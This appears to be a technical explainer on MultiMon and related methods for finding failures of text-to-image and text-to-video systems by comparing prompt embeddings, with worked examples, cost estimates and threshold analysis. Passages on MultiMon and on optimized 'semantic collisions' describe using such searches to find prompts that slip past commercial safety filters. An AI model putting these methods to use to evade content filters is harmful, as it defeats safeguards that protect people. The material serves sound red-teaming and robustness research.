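# Finding failures of text-to-image and text-to-video systems by comparing prompt embeddings

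## How a prompt becomes an image or a video

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt, and a text-to-video system produces a short clip from one. The two main parts of both systems are a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and a generator, which makes the picture or clip from those vectors. In most designs the generator has no other access to the prompt, so if a detail is missing from the vectors, the generator can get it right only by luck.

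This division of labour makes it possible to look for errors without generating images or videos. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a program that searches for erroneous agreement, where the encoder turns two prompts with different meanings into nearly identical vectors. In one example, one prompt describes a table with a few cups and the other a table with many. If both prompts get almost the same vector, the system will probably draw at least one of them wrongly. How likely that is depends on the steps between prompt and image, most of which can be illustrated with the prompt "a table with few cups".

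### From words to vectors

A small program called the tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each one with its number in that list. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a red cube", which becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be".

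The details vary with the encoder. Many early image generators used the text encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and captions in one vector space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP's tokenizer, which lower-cases the text, splits it into tokens from a list of 49,152, and adds a marker at each end of the sequence. "A table with few cups" contains only common words, so it most likely becomes seven tokens, one for each word and two for the markers.

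The text encoder is a neural network that starts with one vector for each token and revises all of them over several layers, twelve in the base version of CLIP. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, so the vector for "cups" can reflect that the cups are few. In CLIP, a token draws on the tokens before it but not on those after it. In "a table with few cups" and "a table with many cups", the vectors for the opening marker and for "a", "table" and "with" are therefore identical, and any difference in meaning can appear only in the vectors from the fourth word onward.

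The encoder outputs the prompt's embedding, a term that can mean two things. The token embeddings are the whole sequence, one vector per token. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released image generators, each vector has 768 numbers, so the seven tokens yield 5,376. The pooled embedding is a single vector that represents the whole prompt. To produce it, CLIP takes the vector for the closing marker, which can contain information from every word because it comes after them all, and projects it into the space that captions and images share.

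Generators differ in whether they use token embeddings, a pooled embedding or both. According to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use only CLIP's token embeddings, while SDXL uses both. Stable Diffusion 3 uses token embeddings as well as a pooled one because, according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the pooled embedding keeps only coarse-grained information about the text. Many newer systems add a language model to CLIP or replace CLIP with one, but they still give the generator a sequence of token embeddings.

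### From vectors to a picture

Most openly documented generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation this takes by working on a compressed version of the picture, and Stable Diffusion follows their design. With compression by a factor of 8 in each direction, one of the settings they tried, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The generator fills the grid with random numbers. A neural network estimates the noise in the grid, the program removes some of it, and the result goes back into the network for the next step. At the end, a decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass. Podell and colleagues used 50 steps for the pictures comparing SDXL with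 its predecessors. The text encoder needs to run only once per prompt.

The prompt enters at every step, in Rombach and colleagues' design through cross-attention. Each cell of the grid yields a query vector, and each token embedding yields two vectors, a key and a value. The network compares the cell's query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes the cell an average of the values with those weights. In symbols:

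Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in each query, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. A cell where a cup is taking shape might give most of its weight to "cups" and some to "few". If the vectors for "few" and "many" are nearly the same, swapping them barely changes the average. Two runs from the same noise should then give similar pictures, although small differences can add up over fifty steps. Runs from different noise give different pictures even for the same prompt, so a single correct picture is weak evidence that the system handles the prompt reliably.

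A text-to-video system follows the same outline, but its grid also extends through time. Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026), in *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, describe the typical system as a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder that turns the final result into frames. Many recent models denoise all the frames together, which helps keep the table the same from the first frame to the last.

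In *PhysVid*, Pathak, Arani and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on five-second clips of 81 frames. They point out that in the usual design every location in every frame uses the same token embeddings, and nothing links a part of the prompt to a part of the clip. In earlier studies they cite, the attention on action words hardly changed during a video, and the motion was frozen or incoherent. An encoder's error therefore affects the whole clip. If the embedding does not separate "few" from "many", later frames get no new information from the prompt. Video can also contain mistakes that a still picture cannot, such as two events in the wrong order.

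### Measuring how close two embeddings are

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

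Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per prompt, and gave (3, 4) for "a table with few cups", (4, 3) for "a table with many cups" and (−4, 3) for "a dog on a beach". All three vectors have length 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. The dot product of the two table prompts is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The dot product of the "few cups" and dog prompts is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so their similarity is also 0. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) would change neither similarity, because similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

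Reviewing earlier work in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) note that CLIP's embeddings lie on a thin shell that is not centred on the origin. This shared offset makes the vectors point partly the same way whatever their content, so even unrelated captions can have a cosine similarity well above 0, and no single threshold for "too similar" works for every encoder. Cosine similarity also needs one vector per prompt, usually the pooled embedding, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 never receives that vector.

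### What CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768, using a method called contrastive training. For each batch, an image encoder produced one vector per image and the text encoder produced one pooled embedding per caption. The training program then computed the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, and adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the more than one billion wrong pairs. Radford and colleagues had first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but switched to matching whole captions with images because the model learned far more efficiently that way.

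In most batches, the nouns are enough to match an image to its caption. A photograph of a table with few cups has to be closer to its own caption than to 32,767 others about dogs, cars and weddings, and the word "few" helps only in the rare case that one of those others describes a table with many cups. Word order is rarely needed either. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-search collections, and most of the models they tested matched captions to images nearly as well as before. Negation has the further problem that captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found negation words in only 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection that others have used to train open versions of CLIP.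 Even those words often have nothing to do with the image. For example, one caption for a picture of ribs says that the cook "will NOT fail".

Tests of the trained models fit this account. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, gave CLIP images with four descriptions each. On one image collection, it picked the right description 82% of the time when that description affirmed something and 3% when it was a negation. Guessing would have given 25%, so the 3% points to a systematic bias. CLIP's typical mistake was to choose a sentence saying that an object plainly in the picture was absent, as one would expect if it responds to the noun and ignores the "not". Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

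Changing the training gives better evidence of whether training is the cause. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on batches that included very similar images and captions with swapped words. Its accuracy at picking the correctly ordered caption from a set that also contained four scrambled versions rose from 46% to 86% on one of the collections. The network can evidently record word order when the task requires it. A theoretical result also suggests that training is the cause. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves, under certain assumptions about how images and captions arise, that some text encoders reach the optimum of CLIP's training objective and still cannot tell a caption from a version with two words swapped. The proof does not show that CLIP is one of these encoders.

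CLIP's embedding of a caption can contain information that its cosine similarity with an image barely reflects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear classifiers on CLIP's embeddings of captions about two objects with different attributes, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. The classifiers identified which attribute belonged to which object at least 99% of the time on combinations that were not in the training data. But when the researchers used the cosine similarity between image and caption to choose between the true caption and one with the attributes swapped, CLIP was right only 50% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence of a direction in CLIP's embedding space that corresponds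 to negation.

So the information can be present in an embedding and still make little difference to a similarity score. In the two-number example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are different vectors even though their similarity score is 0.96. A generator that had learned to use the difference could draw both tables correctly.

### Two kinds of failure

An output can fail to match its prompt, as when a request for few cups produces a table crowded with them. It can also be harmful, as with a sexual image of a real person. A harmful image may match its prompt exactly, and most mismatches are harmless, but sometimes an output has both problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention a case in which DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, received a prompt about a disabled woman leading a meeting and instead depicted someone in the audience as disabled.

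Comparing embeddings mainly finds mismatches. It can show that two prompts with different meanings get nearly the same vectors, but it doesn't measure whether either picture would be harmful. Tong and colleagues therefore report failures such as "ignores negation" and "confuses quantifiers". They also use MultiMon to help find prompts that get past commercial safety filters.

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail or cause harm, focuses more on harm. Another way to find failures is to use an output-based judge, a classifier or vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) that inspects a finished image or video. For instance, Spingarn and colleagues had Gemma-3 compare two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one or report no preference. Such a judge can check for mismatches with the prompt and for harm, but only after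 the generator has finished.

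## Why similar embeddings signal an error, and what the comparison saves

MultiMon relies on an observation by Tong and colleagues that if two inputs differ in meaning but produce the same output, at least one output must be wrong. The argument needs a little more care for generators, because their pictures vary with the starting noise. It also depends on conditions that real systems only partly meet.

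### The argument

Suppose an encoder gives "a table with few cups" and "a table with many cups" identical embeddings. The generator works only from the embedding and the noise, so both prompts produce the same picture when the noise is the same. The table can't have both few cups and many, so the picture is wrong for at least one of the prompts.

With different noise, the system may get both prompts right by luck. But that luck has a limit, because equal embeddings give every possible picture the same probability under both prompts. Say that 30% of the system's pictures show few cups. It will then be right 30% of the time when the prompt asks for few, and at most 70% of the time when the prompt asks for many. The error rates are 70% and at least 30%, which add up to at least 100%. The same holds for any other split:

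err₁ + err₂ ≥ 1

Here err₁ and err₂ are the shares of runs in which the system gets each prompt wrong. At least one prompt must therefore fail in at least half of its runs. If a tester runs each prompt once, the chance that both pictures are right is at most one in four.

MultiMon needs only a judgement that two prompts differ in meaning, so nobody has to specify what a correct picture would look like. The judgement comes from a reference model, a second model that also turns sentences into vectors. Tong and colleagues contrast MultiMon with methods that rely on known correct answers to find groups of inputs on which a classifier does badly.

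The argument doesn't depend on how the generator works or on whether it makes pictures. In principle, it also applies to a language model that gives the same answer to two questions whose correct answers differ, but a tester would usually have to generate the answers before comparing them. With image and video systems, the tester can see the agreement in the prompt embeddings before generating any images or videos.

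### When the argument holds

Similar embeddings signal an error only if the generator gets all its information about the prompt from the embeddings being compared. Comparing pooled embeddings is not enough for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses only token embeddings. In a system that combines CLIP with a language model, the language model may distinguish two prompts that CLIP encodes similarly, so a tester has to compare the output of both encoders. Some systems also accept more than text, and a reference photograph could supply the detail that the text embedding lacks. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs to Gemini Omni Flash, which it recommends as the default video model.

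The difference in meaning must also be visible in the output. "A nice house" and "a lovely house" are different phrases, but almost any picture that suits one suits the other. If s is the share of the system's outputs that would be correct for both prompts, the inequality becomes:

err₁ + err₂ ≥ 1 − s

The medium can affect whether a difference is visible. Tong and colleagues give the example of "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion". A photograph usually freezes the blades, so most still pictures of a turbine would fit either prompt. If 90% of them would, the error rates need only add up to 10%. A video shows whether the blades are turning, so s is close to zero and at least one prompt must fail about half the time or more. When they gave "a wind turbine at rest" to VideoFusion, an openly released text-to-video system, it produced a clip of a spinning turbine. The same pair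 of embeddings can therefore be a false alarm (a flagged pair for which the system gets both outputs right) in an image generator and a real failure in a video generator that uses the same encoder.

Finally, the embeddings must be close enough. Different prompts rarely have identical embeddings, so the argument has to survive a small gap between them. How small depends on how quickly the generator's outputs change as the embedding changes. Let a and b be the two embeddings, and suppose that moving from one to the other changes the probability of any set of pictures by at most L times the distance between them. The inequality then loses that amount:

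err₁ + err₂ ≥ 1 − s − L‖a − b‖

For vectors of length 1, the distance follows from the cosine similarity:

‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b))

A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 0.28. If L is 1 and no picture suits both prompts, the error rates add up to at least 0.72, so one prompt fails in at least 36% of runs. If L is 4, the right-hand side is negative and the inequality doesn't guarantee any errors. Tong and colleagues count a newly written pair as a success for their method if its similarity is above 0.88. At 0.88, the distance is 0.49, and the guarantee disappears once L exceeds about 2.

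They don't estimate L for any generator. They chose 0.88 by generating images and checking how often pairs at different similarities went wrong. This is a sensible substitute, but it makes the threshold specific to the encoder and generators they tested. For real pairs, high similarity suggests an error but doesn't prove one. A generator can learn to use small differences between embeddings, perhaps including differences in length that cosine similarity ignores, and some near-identical embeddings do lead to two correct pictures.

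### What the argument leaves open

Even with equal embeddings, the inequality bounds only the sum of the error rates, so it doesn't show which prompt fails. The system might always draw many cups and be wrong only for "few", or it might switch between few and many at random. Both prompts can also fail, for example if "a sky with two balloons" and "a sky with three balloons" share an embedding and the system usually draws five balloons.

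The embeddings alone can't show whether the system defaults to whichever scene was more common in its training data. VideoFusion's spinning turbine is consistent with this possibility, but one example is weak evidence. To find examples of failures, Tong and colleagues ran both prompts of a pair and picked out an incorrect output.

Low similarity between two prompts does not show that the system will draw them correctly, because the generator can still draw both wrongly when the encoder separates them well.

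### The cost of scanning a corpus

One of the two collections that Tong and colleagues searched was MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Its 616,767 captions form about 190 billion pairs (616,767 × 616,766 / 2). But a caption's embedding doesn't depend on what it is paired with, so the encoder needs to process each caption only once. The whole search takes 616,767 passes through the text encoder and none through the generator.

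The comparisons themselves take little computation. If a program first scales every vector to length 1, the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product. With 768 numbers per vector, that takes 768 multiplications and about as many additions, so all 190 billion pairs take about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. A processor that performs ten trillion operations a second would need about half a minute. Computing every pair's similarity with the reference model too roughly doubles the work if its vectors also have 768 numbers.

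Memory is a minor problem. At four bytes per number, the CLIP vectors take up about 1.9 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Storing all 190 billion similarities would take about 760 gigabytes, but computing them in blocks and keeping only the suspicious pairs avoids this. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of captions, but even with ten times as many captions, the same processor would take only about 50 minutes.

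The scan of MS-COCO flagged 2,131,440 pairs, or about one in 89,000. The other collection, SNLI, contains sentences for research on whether one statement follows from another. Its 157,351 sentences form about 12.4 billion pairs, so even a rate of about one in 365,000 gave 33,922 flagged pairs.

### The cost of generating outputs instead

Some of the systems that Tong and colleagues tested in 2023 took over a minute per output. At one minute per output, one machine would need about 428 days to generate an output for every MS-COCO caption, and someone would still have to check the results.

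Image generators have since become much faster. According to Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash*, the image model Nano Banana 2 Lite generates a picture in 4 seconds, which cuts the 428 days to 29. According to NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, a small model from the German company Black Forest Labs takes under a second at best. At one second per picture, the job takes about a week. Video is still slow. Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* lists a wait of 11 seconds to 6 minutes per clip, so generating the clips one after another would take between 79 days and seven years.

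Price is a better measure than time because commercial services can handle many requests at once. The table applies the prices that Google Cloud listed in late November 2026 to the MS-COCO captions. The price of FLUX.2 [klein], the model on NVIDIA's page, comes from Black Forest Labs' *Welcome to the forest*. The embedding row assumes 15 tokens per caption, and the video rows assume four-second clips at 720p, without sound for the two Veo models.

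| Output for each caption | Price of one | Price of 616,767 |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding (Gemini Embedding 2) | $0.000003 | $2 |
| Image (FLUX.2 [klein] 4B) | from $0.014 | from $8,600 |
| Image (Nano Banana 2.1) | $0.034 | $21,000 |
| Image (Nano Banana Pro) | $0.134 | $83,000 |
| Video (Veo 3.1 Lite) | $0.12 | $74,000 |
| Video (Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash) | $0.28 | $171,000 |
| Video (Veo 3.1) | $0.80 | $493,000 |

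Google Cloud halves the price of Nano Banana images for customers who can wait for a batch to finish. A 360p clip from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs a third as much as one at 720p, so using 360p would reduce that row to about $57,000. That resolution is probably enough to see whether a turbine is turning.

The case for avoiding the generator is therefore weaker for still images than it was in 2023. A company can now generate a picture for every caption in MS-COCO for less than the price of a small car, although one picture per caption is little evidence of how reliably the system handles that caption. Generating video still costs much more than comparing embeddings, and longer clips or repeated runs multiply the difference.

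The embedding price in the table is only a rough guide to what encoding costs, because an actual test has to use the generator's own text encoder. Outsiders usually can't access a closed system's encoder, so they can only find pairs with another encoder and try them on the system, which may not confuse the same prompts.

The saving also depends on how many of the flagged pairs are used. MS-COCO yielded more than three times as many flagged pairs as it has captions, so a tester who generated pictures for all of them could end up paying for much of the corpus. Tong and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. Generating both pictures for 150 pairs would cost about $10 with Nano Banana 2.1, and both clips about $240 with Veo 3.1.

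One could also generate outputs for a random sample of captions instead of the whole corpus. A thousand captions would be enough to estimate how often a generator fails on ordinary captions, and generating the images with Nano Banana 2.1 would cost $34. But if only one caption in 10,000 exposes a particular confusion, a sample of that size will probably miss it, while an embedding scan covers the whole corpus. Which approach finds more confirmed failures for the money depends on how many of the flagged pairs turn out to be real failures.

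The results of a scan also apply to every generator built on the same encoder. Tong and colleagues tried their CLIP pairs on three systems released within a month of their writing the paper, two of them within two weeks, and found failures in all three without a new search.

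## Collecting suspicious pairs: encoder, reference model, corpus and thresholds

MultiMon begins by scanning a corpus for suspicious pairs, a stage that Tong and colleagues call scraping. The stage needs a collection of sentences, a reference model and the target encoder, which is the text encoder under test. It has four steps:

1. Embed every sentence in the corpus twice, once with the target encoder and once with the reference model.
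2. Drop every pair whose reference embeddings have a cosine similarity at or above a cutoff τ, because the two sentences probably mean the same thing.
3. Rank the remaining pairs by the cosine similarity of their target embeddings.
4. Keep the n pairs at the top of the ranking.

If f is the target encoder and g the reference model, the program looks for the n pairs of sentences x and y with the highest value of

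cos(f(x), f(y)), subject to cos(g(x), g(y)) < τ

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt used CLIP as the target encoder and DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, as the reference model, with τ = 0.7 and n = 150. They chose 150 because the next stage puts all the pairs into a language model's prompt, and that many fit. n can be larger with a model that accepts longer prompts. Their published code, *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Models with Language Models*, lets the user change the corpus and the number of pairs, which default to MS-COCO and 150.

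The paper's text is a better guide for rebuilding the program than its printed pseudocode, which omits the ranking. The pseudocode loops over all pairs, keeps those with a reference similarity of at most τ and sends them to the language model, without using CLIP. Most pairs in any corpus are unrelated and pass the reference check, so on MS-COCO this version would keep the great majority of the 190 billion pairs.

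If the generator receives a sequence of token embeddings, the tester has to decide how to compare two sequences. Averaging each sequence into one vector is simple, but a difference in a single token then has little effect on the result. Concatenating the embeddings preserves that difference, but an extra word near the beginning shifts every token after it, so two paraphrases can look far apart.

### An example with four captions

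The scores in this table are invented. The corpus consists of four captions, which form six pairs:

- A: "a table with a few cups"
- B: "a few cups on a table"
- C: "a table with many cups"
- D: "a dog on a beach"

| Pair | Target similarity | Reference similarity | Result with τ = 0.7 and n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.96 | Dropped as a paraphrase |
| A and C | 0.95 | 0.64 | Kept, rank 1 |
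| B and C | 0.93 | 0.61 | Kept, rank 2 |
| B and D | 0.53 | 0.06 | Rank 3, below the top two |
| A and D | 0.52 | 0.05 | Rank 4, below the top two |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.04 | Rank 5, below the top two |

Without the reference check, the top pair would be A and B, two captions that describe the same picture. Without the ranking, the program would keep five pairs, including three about a dog that the encoder separates well from the cups. With τ at 0.6, the program would lose both useful pairs and return only pairs with the dog.

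The two pairs it does return show the same confusion between "few" and "many". Such repetition could easily occur in MS-COCO, which has about five captions for each photograph, so one confusion may fill many of the 150 places. Letting each caption appear in only one kept pair is a simple remedy, but it wouldn't remove the repetition here if the corpus contained another caption with "many".

### Choosing the corpus

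A scan can find a pair only if the corpus contains both halves. If the corpus lacks "a forest with no trees", the scan can't show that the encoder confuses it with "a forest filled with trees". The choice of corpus therefore affects which types of failure the scan finds. Tong and colleagues found that only MS-COCO led to "temporal differences", such as confusing something that is happening with something about to happen, and only SNLI led to "numerical differences", such as two children and four. They conclude that a very diverse corpus, or several corpora together, would work best.

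A larger corpus forms more pairs, but size alone doesn't explain the number of flagged pairs. MS-COCO has about 4 times as many sentences as SNLI and 15 times as many pairs, yet it yielded 63 times as many flagged pairs. One possible reason is that its captions all describe everyday photographs, so many of them resemble one another.

Captions also differ from what people type into an image generator. A company that runs a generator can scan its users' prompts to find confusions that affect actual requests. Tong and colleagues argue that this gives defenders an advantage, since outsiders looking for weaknesses have to rely on public collections. The advantage is probably real but limited, because public captions were enough to find failures in several commercial systems.

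### Choosing the reference model

Scanning with a sentence-embedding model such as DistilRoBERTa takes little compute, but two sentences can be close in general meaning and still require different pictures. Tong and colleagues set the threshold τ as low as 0.7 to avoid duplicates, and acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score above it.

A reference cutoff can discard many valid pairs. Two of the researchers later judged whether each newly written pair would produce visually identical images, and found that most would not, at every level of DistilRoBERTa similarity. The team therefore applied no reference cutoff to the new pairs. A strict cutoff is defensible for the corpus scan because the program needs only 150 good examples out of millions, but it is a poor choice for a tester who wants a complete list of the encoder's confusions.

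The reference model may also miss the same differences as the target encoder. If neither model separates "with clouds" from "without clouds", the pair gets a high reference similarity and step 2 removes it. This is a real possibility with DistilRoBERTa because it descends from BERT, an earlier language model. Tong and colleagues cite work reporting that BERT has trouble with negation. A reference model with a different design and different training data is less likely to make the same mistakes.

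Another option is to give a language model both sentences and ask whether they call for different pictures. This question is closer to what the tester needs to know. The tester can also specify the medium, so that the resting and moving wind turbines count as different for video but perhaps not for still images.

Research on removing concepts from image generators gives some support for asking a language model. To erase "dog", a developer has to know which other phrases refer to dogs. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, found that distances between CLIP embeddings are a bad guide to this. For example, "dog" is closer to "cat" (0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539). If the vectors have length 1, these distances correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.91 and 0.85. They had a language model list the related and unrelated concepts instead, and their method balanced erasing and preserving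 concepts better than the alternatives they tested. Their evidence concerns CLIP and single concepts, so it doesn't show that a sentence-embedding model would fail in the same way on whole captions.

A language model is slower because it has to read every pair separately. At one second per pair, the 190 billion pairs in MS-COCO would take about 6,000 years, but a shortlist of 10,000 would take under three hours. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of reference model. An embedding model with a generous cutoff, perhaps 0.9, can remove the obvious paraphrases from the whole corpus, and a language model can then check the highest-ranked pairs that remain.

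### Why a raw cutoff misleads

Ranking the pairs is safer than flagging every pair whose target similarity exceeds a fixed number, because the offset that an encoder's embeddings share can dominate the similarity score.

Suppose every prompt's vector has length 1 and 90% of its squared length lies along one common direction c, also of length 1. The remaining 10% lies along a direction r that depends on the prompt and is at right angles to c. Two prompts then have the vectors

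v₁ = √0.9 · c + √0.1 · r₁

v₂ = √0.9 · c + √0.1 · r₂

Because both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is their dot product. The terms that combine c with r₁ or r₂ are zero, which leaves

cos(v₁, v₂) = 0.9 + 0.1 × (r₁ · r₂)

If the prompts are unrelated and their remainders are at right angles, r₁ · r₂ is 0 and the similarity is 0.9. A tester who flagged everything above 0.88 would flag every such pair in the corpus.

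Subtracting the mean solves the problem in this example. Over many prompts, the remainders point in different directions and nearly cancel out, so the average vector is close to √0.9 · c. Subtracting it from each prompt's vector leaves √0.1 · r₁ and √0.1 · r₂, whose cosine similarity is r₁ · r₂ = 0. Two related prompts with r₁ · r₂ = 0.5 would score 0.95 before the subtraction and 0.5 after it, so the gap between related and unrelated prompts grows from 0.05 to 0.5.

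For any common share p, the similarity s left after subtracting the mean follows from the raw similarity:

s = (raw − p) / (1 − p)

Tong and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.88 for newly written pairs. This cutoff corresponds to s = 0.76 when p is 0.5, but to s = −0.2 when p is 0.9, which is lower than the score of two unrelated prompts.

CLIP's common component is substantial but smaller than 90%. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured embeddings of MS-COCO captions before scaling them to length 1. The mean caption vector was 1.03 times as long as the typical distance of a caption from that mean. The common component therefore accounts for about 51% of the average squared length (1.03² / (1.03² + 1)), so unrelated captions should score around 0.5. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower average, around 0.3,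 for pairs of MS-COCO captions and for pairs of images, and an average of zero after subtracting the mean. The two papers may have used different versions of CLIP, which could explain the difference. If embeddings with 768 numbers each were spread evenly in all directions, the similarity of unrelated texts would usually be within a few hundredths of zero, far below both results.

*Diversity and Diffusion* (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023) reports much higher CLIP similarities between prompts, from 0.70 to 0.90. These appear to be averages over prompts for the same object, because a set of plain prompts compared with itself scores exactly 1, which would be impossible if the average included pairs of different objects, such as a hammer and a quail. The figures are therefore little help in estimating the similarity of unrelated prompts. The 0.70 comes from comparing plain object names with longer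 prompts that add details of size, style and position, so added wording can lower the similarity of two prompts about the same object to that level.

Unrelated inputs can have a high similarity even when the encoder is untrained. *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of the distance between image and text embeddings, found that networks with random weights give pairs of inputs an average similarity well above zero, and that each random starting point produces a different common direction. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) points out that the average similarity also varies between trained sentence encoders. If the reference model is replaced, a τ of 0.7 chosen for DistilRoBERTa may therefore be far too strict or too lax for the new model.

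Ranking avoids part of the problem, because if every prompt has the same common share, the common component raises all similarities without changing which 150 pairs rank highest. But the share varies, since Levi and Gilboa found that captions of ordinary scenes lie closer to the mean than unusual captions. Two unrelated captions with a common share of 70% each would score 0.7, and two with 30% each would score 0.3. Pairs of ordinary captions therefore tend to rank higher, and subtracting the mean before computing the similarities removes most of that advantage.

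The subtraction changes only how the tester scores a pair. The generator still receives the original embeddings, and subtracting the same vector from both doesn't change the distance between them. A tester who wants a cutoff that carries over to other encoders can set it by frequency, for example by computing the similarity of a million random pairs and using the value that only one in 10,000 exceeds.

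### Large corpora and narrow domains

Comparing all pairs is quick for MS-COCO but not for a web-scale collection. The 400 million captions of LAION-400M form about 80 quadrillion pairs, and the processor that scans MS-COCO in half a minute would need about 140 days to compare them. Approximate nearest-neighbour search makes this manageable by organising the vectors in advance, so that the program compares each caption with only a small part of the corpus, but it misses some close pairs. If it retrieves 50 neighbours per caption, the reference model has at most 20 billion pairs to check. Many of a web caption's nearest neighbours will be copies of it and may fill all 50 places, so the tester should remove duplicates first.

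In *Unveiling Glitches*, Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024) stored image embeddings in a vector database, retrieved the ten images most similar to a query image according to CLIP and according to a second image encoder, and looked for cases where the two lists disagreed. Comparing lists needs no similarity cutoff, but the tenth neighbour in a small collection may not be similar at all, and two lists can disagree without either encoder being wrong.

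A tester may also care about only one use of the system. For self-driving cars, Tong and colleagues added a filter to the scan by asking GPT-3.5 whether the difference between the two sentences in each pair mattered for self-driving. Because the filter tests the difference and not just the topic, a pair of captions about a red and a blue parked car could fail it. The remaining pairs yielded five types of failure, including confusion between following a truck closely and following it at a safe distance.

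In the printed pseudocode, this check comes inside the loop over all pairs, which would require billions of calls to the language model. Ranking the pairs first, then checking them in order until enough have passed, takes far fewer calls. Filtering helps when the corpus covers the domain but other topics dominate. If the corpus doesn't cover the domain, the tester has to ask for suitable examples when generating new pairs.

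### Constructing pairs by optimization

Instead of searching a corpus, a program can construct a text whose embedding matches that of a given sentence. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) use the term "semantic collision" for a text that is unrelated to the original but that a model treats as equivalent. They attacked models that compare texts, not image generators, but Tong and colleagues suggest that the technique could replace their own corpus scan.

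The method starts with a blend of every word in the vocabulary at each position of the new text. Because the similarity score changes smoothly with the proportions in each blend, the program can calculate which small changes would raise the score and apply them repeatedly. It then replaces the blends with real words from left to right, keeping several promising versions. If the score can still improve, it turns the words back into blends and repeats the process.

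These collisions are usually gibberish. To get more natural text, Song and colleagues added a term for how probable a language model finds it. For an original sentence x and a collision c, the program then maximizes

(1 − β) · S(x, c) + β · log P(c)

where S is the similarity score, P is the probability according to the language model, and β sets the balance between them. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, the model under attack classified collisions as paraphrases with 97% confidence on average. In a test of reply suggestions, it ranked the collision first 99% of the time with the unrestricted method and 86% of the time with the natural one.

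Optimization needs no corpus and can find confusions that no collection contains, but it requires full access to the encoder's parameters, which rules out closed systems. Gibberish is also weak evidence of an error, because a meaningless string has no correct picture and the generator may draw the original sentence correctly. Corpus pairs avoid this problem because people wrote both prompts, and they are easier to sort into types such as "ignores negation". Collisions seem better suited to security testing, which checks whether a strange-looking prompt can produce an image that a filter would block if the user asked for it plainly.

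### Searching over images

The same search works for image encoders, with images in place of sentences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) uses it to find CLIP-blind pairs, which are visibly different images that CLIP's image encoder embeds almost identically. The reference model is DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The search covered two image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, and returned pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6.

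The researchers wanted to test language models that accept images, many of which use CLIP to process them. For 150 pairs, they wrote simple questions about the difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. When a pair counted only if both answers were right, all the 2023 models tested except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than guessing. The result supports the idea behind MultiMon in a different setting, because agreement between embeddings led to errors in systems built on the encoder.

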